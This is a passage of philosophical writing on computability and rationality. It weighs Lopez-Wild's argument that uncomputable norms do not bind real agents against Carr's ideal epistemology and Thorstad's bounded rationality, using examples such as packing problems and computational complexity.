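Many of the theorems so far concern things that no algorithm can do. For example, no computable, coherent credence function gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. Lopez-Wild thinks that such results limit what rationality can require. His argument has two premises:

1. No real agent can compute more than a Turing machine can.
2. Rationality does not require an agent to do what she cannot do.

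If both are true, a norm that no algorithm can satisfy does not bind any real agent. Lopez-Wild explains in a footnote that he is not claiming that real agents ought to violate such a norm.

### What real agents can compute

The first premise goes further than Turing's analysis, which covered a person calculating on paper by fixed rules. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, report a widespread belief that Turing machines can simulate the human brain, which they call the Church–Turing thesis. This belief is a hypothesis about the physical world, so no theorem establishes it, but nobody has built a device that reliably computes an uncomputable function.

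Chance does not provide a counterexample. If someone tosses a coin forever, with probability 1 the results form a sequence that no algorithm can print. But if a machine with a coin has a positive probability of correctly computing a particular function, a machine without a coin can compute that function too.

It is harder to say what it means for a mortal agent to compute a function with infinitely many inputs. She answers only finitely many questions in her life, each to finite accuracy, and any such list of answers fits both computable and uncomputable functions. For example, her answers could not show whether her probability for heads is Specker's number s or a fraction very close to it. The premise must therefore be about her general method of answering questions, including those she will never live to consider. People seem to have such methods, since someone who has learned to add knows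 how to add numbers too long for her to read.

The argument also needs a theorem showing that no computable agent can meet the standard. Lopez-Wild writes that if conditionalization is not computable in general, no real agent can satisfy it. This does not follow. Although some computable credences have no computable update on exact measurements, an agent with other credences, or with a noisy instrument, can conditionalize. In contrast, no coherent computable credence function achieves certainty about arithmetic.

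Even then, an agent may be able to get closer over time. A logical inductor is an algorithm whose probability for each theorem converges to 1. So the argument may show that a real agent needn't be certain of every theorem today, but it doesn't show that she can decline to use such an algorithm.

### What "can" means

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) defends norms that nobody can satisfy. Ideal epistemology asks what perfectly rational believers with unlimited computing power would believe. Carr holds that its norms apply to ordinary people, who fail to meet them. People with somatoparaphrenia, for example, have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. Proof does not change their minds, and in one sense they cannot believe otherwise, but Carr still considers their belief clearly irrational.

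She bases her view on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's standard account of the word "ought". In simplified form, "she ought to do A" is true if she does A in all the best possibilities compatible with the circumstances that the speaker holds fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six. She ought to return them by then. But at 5:40 she is an hour away. Given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true. They rely on the same ranking of possibilities, but the speaker holds more circumstances fixed in the second.

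On this account, "ought" always implies "can" in some sense, but the sense depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. Carr thinks that ideal and ordinary epistemology rank beliefs the same way and differ only in whether they hold cognitive limits fixed. An agent is then required to be certain of every theorem if we hold no such limits fixed, but not if we hold fixed that she computes no more than a Turing machine. To refute the ideal norm, Lopez-Wild would have to show that judgements of rationality must hold the limits of Turing machines fixed.

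Holding them fixed can also leave no best possibility. Suppose we rank agents by which computable sequences they learn, counting one agent as better than another if she learns everything the other does and more. By Putnam's argument, every computable agent fails to learn some computable sequence. If she put half her credence on that sequence, she would learn it as well as everything she could learn before, so for every computable agent there is a better computable one. An unlimited agent can achieve the best result, since Solomonoff's mixture of all computable measures learns every computable sequence. In this case the ideal norm is well defined, while "do as well as a computable agent can" is not.

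### Which limits to hold fixed

Carr mainly objects that norms that allow for limits have no principled basis. Epistemologists usually excuse people for slow thinking and limited memory, but not for wishful thinking, bias or overrating their own driving. Many biases are as universal as the excused limits, and practice can improve memory and deduction too, so neither universality nor room for improvement explains the difference. Carr concludes that people draw the line by convention, or move it to suit the context.

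Carr makes a similar point about which inferences people accept. Her character Fictional Lagrange immediately infers from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. His rule can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call his belief a lucky guess. Drawing on work by Sinan Dogramaci, Carr explains this by saying that we call people rational to identify those whose word we can trust. To do that, a community has to agree on a short list of inferences that its members can check, and many different lists would work equally well. Ideal epistemology needs no list, since an unlimited believer can use every valid rule.

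Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that cognitive science already supplies a principled way to decide which limits to hold fixed. It distinguishes a mind's *architecture*, the features that stay constant over time and across tasks, from the beliefs and processes that the architecture supports. A person's architecture includes the capacity of her working memory but not its current contents. Thorstad proposes to hold fixed the architecture and nothing else, just as we hold a person's size and strength fixed when we ask whether she should lift a weight. This excuses limited storage and processing speed, but not forgetting a partner's birthday or using unreliable shortcuts when the same mind could have used reliable ones.

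He admits that the line is not perfectly sharp, but most philosophers accept the distinction between culpable and innocent ignorance, which is not sharp either. He also denies that theories of bounded rationality have to rest on conventions. For instance, a theory could combine the same limits with the rule that agents should make their beliefs as accurate as possible. He accepts that, on his proposal, what is rational for someone depends on her abilities and on how much effort it takes her to use them.

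Lopez-Wild wants to avoid this consequence. He shares Carr's preference for a general theory, and compares a theory of rationality for particular people at particular times to a thermodynamics that explains only why his coffee cools. But he objects that on the ideal view a careful planner and someone who relies on horoscopes are both simply irrational. He therefore keeps only the limit on what Turing machines can compute, which is the same for people, computers and dogs, and ignores time, memory and noise.

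Computability does better on Carr's tests than the limits on her list, because everyone is subject to it and no amount of practice removes it. But other limits also pass both tests. For example, as far as anyone knows, nobody will ever carry out 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps of calculation. One could also choose a looser limit and require only that an agent's answers converge to the right ones. Computability is special because it restricts methods without limiting time or memory. That makes it a natural limit for a mathematical theory, but it doesn't show that computability is the right limit for a standard of rationality.

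Thorstad can object that Lopez-Wild still ignores differences between agents. In *Inquiry under bounds*, a post about his book of the same name, he complains that the standard picture of rationality makes the same demands of "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads". A theory that holds only computability fixed also makes the same demands of all these agents.

Lopez-Wild also does not fully recover the principle that "ought" implies "can". His theory drops requirements that no algorithm can meet, but it may keep some that would take an algorithm a billion years to meet, and no real agent can meet those either.

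*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, suggests a more modest role for computability. It argues that anyone who wants robust norms has to check that the main results about idealized believers also hold in other settings. Computable versions of Bayesian theorems provide such checks. For example, convergence to the truth holds in the computable setting, with exceptions that the theory of randomness describes, but certainty about arithmetic does not.

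### Standards and procedures

Another objection is that computability should not be demanded at all. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) treats expected utility theory as an analysis of the value of actions. On this reading, the theory gives a standard for judging choices, and an agent can meet it without calculating anything. A standard can also be useful without being computable. For example, truth is the standard for beliefs about arithmetic, although no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true.

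A packing problem from Bossaerts and colleagues shows how standards and procedures can come apart. A traveller's bag holds at most 265 units of weight, and she wants to pack as much value as she can from these ten items:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

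A sensible quick method is to pack the items with the most value per unit of weight first. This puts A, B, C, D and E in the bag, with a total value of 322 and a weight of 223. Nothing else fits, though item I is only one unit too heavy. But the best possible selection is B, E and H, which together weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. If the traveller was in a hurry, she may have been right to use the quick method even though it led to the wrong choice.

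Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses cases of this kind, in which rational deliberation leads to an irrational act. It also discusses a regress. If an agent must take into account the time and effort that thinking takes, she has to decide how long to think, then how long to think about that, and so on. A defender of the standard can stop the regress by saying that the traveller's choice is rational if it is the best one, however she arrived at it, but then the standard doesn't tell her how to pack.

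Lopez-Wild replies, in his paper on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, that an economist still has to compute a utility function to predict what people will do. This is a good reason for scientists to use computable models. But it doesn't show that an agent whose preferences have no computable utility function is irrational, since she may only be hard to predict.

Bossaerts and colleagues add that people cannot behave "as if" they solved problems that are too hard for them. If someone's choices always matched the results of an infeasible calculation, she would have found those results, so the calculation would be feasible. The same reasoning applies to uncomputable utilities. If a person always chose between two options according to such utilities, and no computable function would have produced the same choices, she would be doing something that no algorithm can do. This reasoning counts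 against the claim that people actually meet the standard, but someone can use the standard to judge people without claiming that they meet it.

Huttegger and colleagues' 2025 argument for computable credences is also about models, and it doesn't require the claim that uncomputable credences are irrational. They argue that computable probability theory is a fitting framework for describing reasoners with bounded computing power, who are more realistic than the usual Bayesian agents. The restriction excludes little, since most of the probability measures that statisticians and philosophers use are computable anyway, as Lopez-Wild points out. It also allows sharper theorems, such as the one that identifies the data on which these agents converge to the truth.

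### Computable but out of reach

One can also object that computability demands too little. Suppose an agent has credences about 300 yes-or-no questions. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If her credences can follow any pattern, she needs a separate number for every combination except the last, which follows from the rest. That is far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, which has about 10⁸⁰. Her credence function is still computable as long as each number is, because there are finitely many of them.

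Bossaerts and colleagues give an example in which an investor watches ten securities for 30 periods. Each security will eventually pay either a dollar or nothing, with equal probability. In every period, each security gives a good or bad signal, which is correct with probability 0.7, so the number of possible series of signals is again 2³⁰⁰. If the signals are independent, the investor can replace the table of all these series with ten short calculations, one for each security, that use only the counts of good and bad signals. Each good signal multiplies the odds that the security will pay by 7/3, and each bad one divides them by 7/3. After 18 good signals and 12 bad ones, the odds are (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1.

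Simple utilities can also help. If the agent's utility is a sum of separate amounts, one for each of the 300 questions, her expected utility is the sum of 300 expected values. This is true even if the answers depend on one another, so she doesn't need the probabilities of whole combinations of answers.

Bossaerts and colleagues also argue from large numbers against Savage's axiom that an agent can rank all her options. Ten goods form 1,024 different bundles, and they say that ranking these could take 102,247,563 comparisons. That figure is the number of ways to rank ten things with ties allowed. The bundles form 523,776 pairs, and a good sorting method compares fewer than 10,000 of them. Still, a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items, and the number of bundles they form has over 12,000 digits, so nobody could rank them all in advance. An agent with a short rule for valuing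 bundles can compare any two when she needs to, but finding the best bundle within a budget may still be too hard.

Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A problem is *tractable* if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. The traveller's packing problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe, without proof, that none exists.

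Individual cases can still be easy. For a bag that holds 265 units, an algorithm can find the best value for every capacity from 0 to 265, taking the items one at a time. With 300 items, this takes fewer than 80,000 steps. The problem becomes hard when the weights are numbers with many digits.

People also do worse on the harder cases. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, participants had five minutes to solve packing problems with 10 to 12 items. The experimenters graded each problem by how many items one has to choose correctly before the quick method completes the best solution. The traveller's problem has grade 3, because she has to start with B, E and H. About 77% of participants solved the problems with grade 0, but only about 7% solved those with grade 4. Participants put more effort into the harder problems, but rarely used the full five minutes.

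Expected utility can be hard to compute even when the probabilities are simple. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 300 times, and an agent wins a dollar if the results satisfy every condition on a long list. One condition might be "toss 1 is heads or toss 7 is tails or toss 20 is heads". Her expected winnings equal the proportion of the 2³⁰⁰ possible results that satisfy all the conditions. Even finding out whether any result satisfies them all is NP-hard when there can be any number of tosses and conditions. If she accepts a small error, however, she can easily estimate her expected winnings by simulating 40,000 series of tosses and counting the wins. With probability above 99.9%, the proportion of wins will be within 0.01 of the true value. Sampling helps less if she has to choose the best of 2³⁰⁰ possible acts, or to condition on an event so rare that it never comes up in her simulations.

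Lopez-Wild can reply that his impossibility results apply to efficient agents too, because if no algorithm can do something, no fast algorithm can. We don't have to settle how much time and memory people have before concluding that they cannot be both coherent and certain of all arithmetic.

Possibility results don't carry over in this way, as learning shows. A computable agent can learn every sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. But if she must also compute her credences in polynomial time, a program can use Putnam's construction to print, in polynomial time, a sequence that she fails to learn, although an agent with more time could learn it.

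So a theorem that a computable agent can satisfy some norm doesn't show that a person or a real computer can. Adding efficiency to the standard by requiring polynomial time wouldn't be enough, because that limits only how running time grows with the size of the input. It doesn't exclude any single finite table, even one with 2³⁰⁰ entries. Excluding the table requires a limit in seconds or units of memory. The right limit would be different for a child and a data centre, so what is rational would again depend on the agent's abilities, as Thorstad accepts and Lopez-Wild hoped to avoid.
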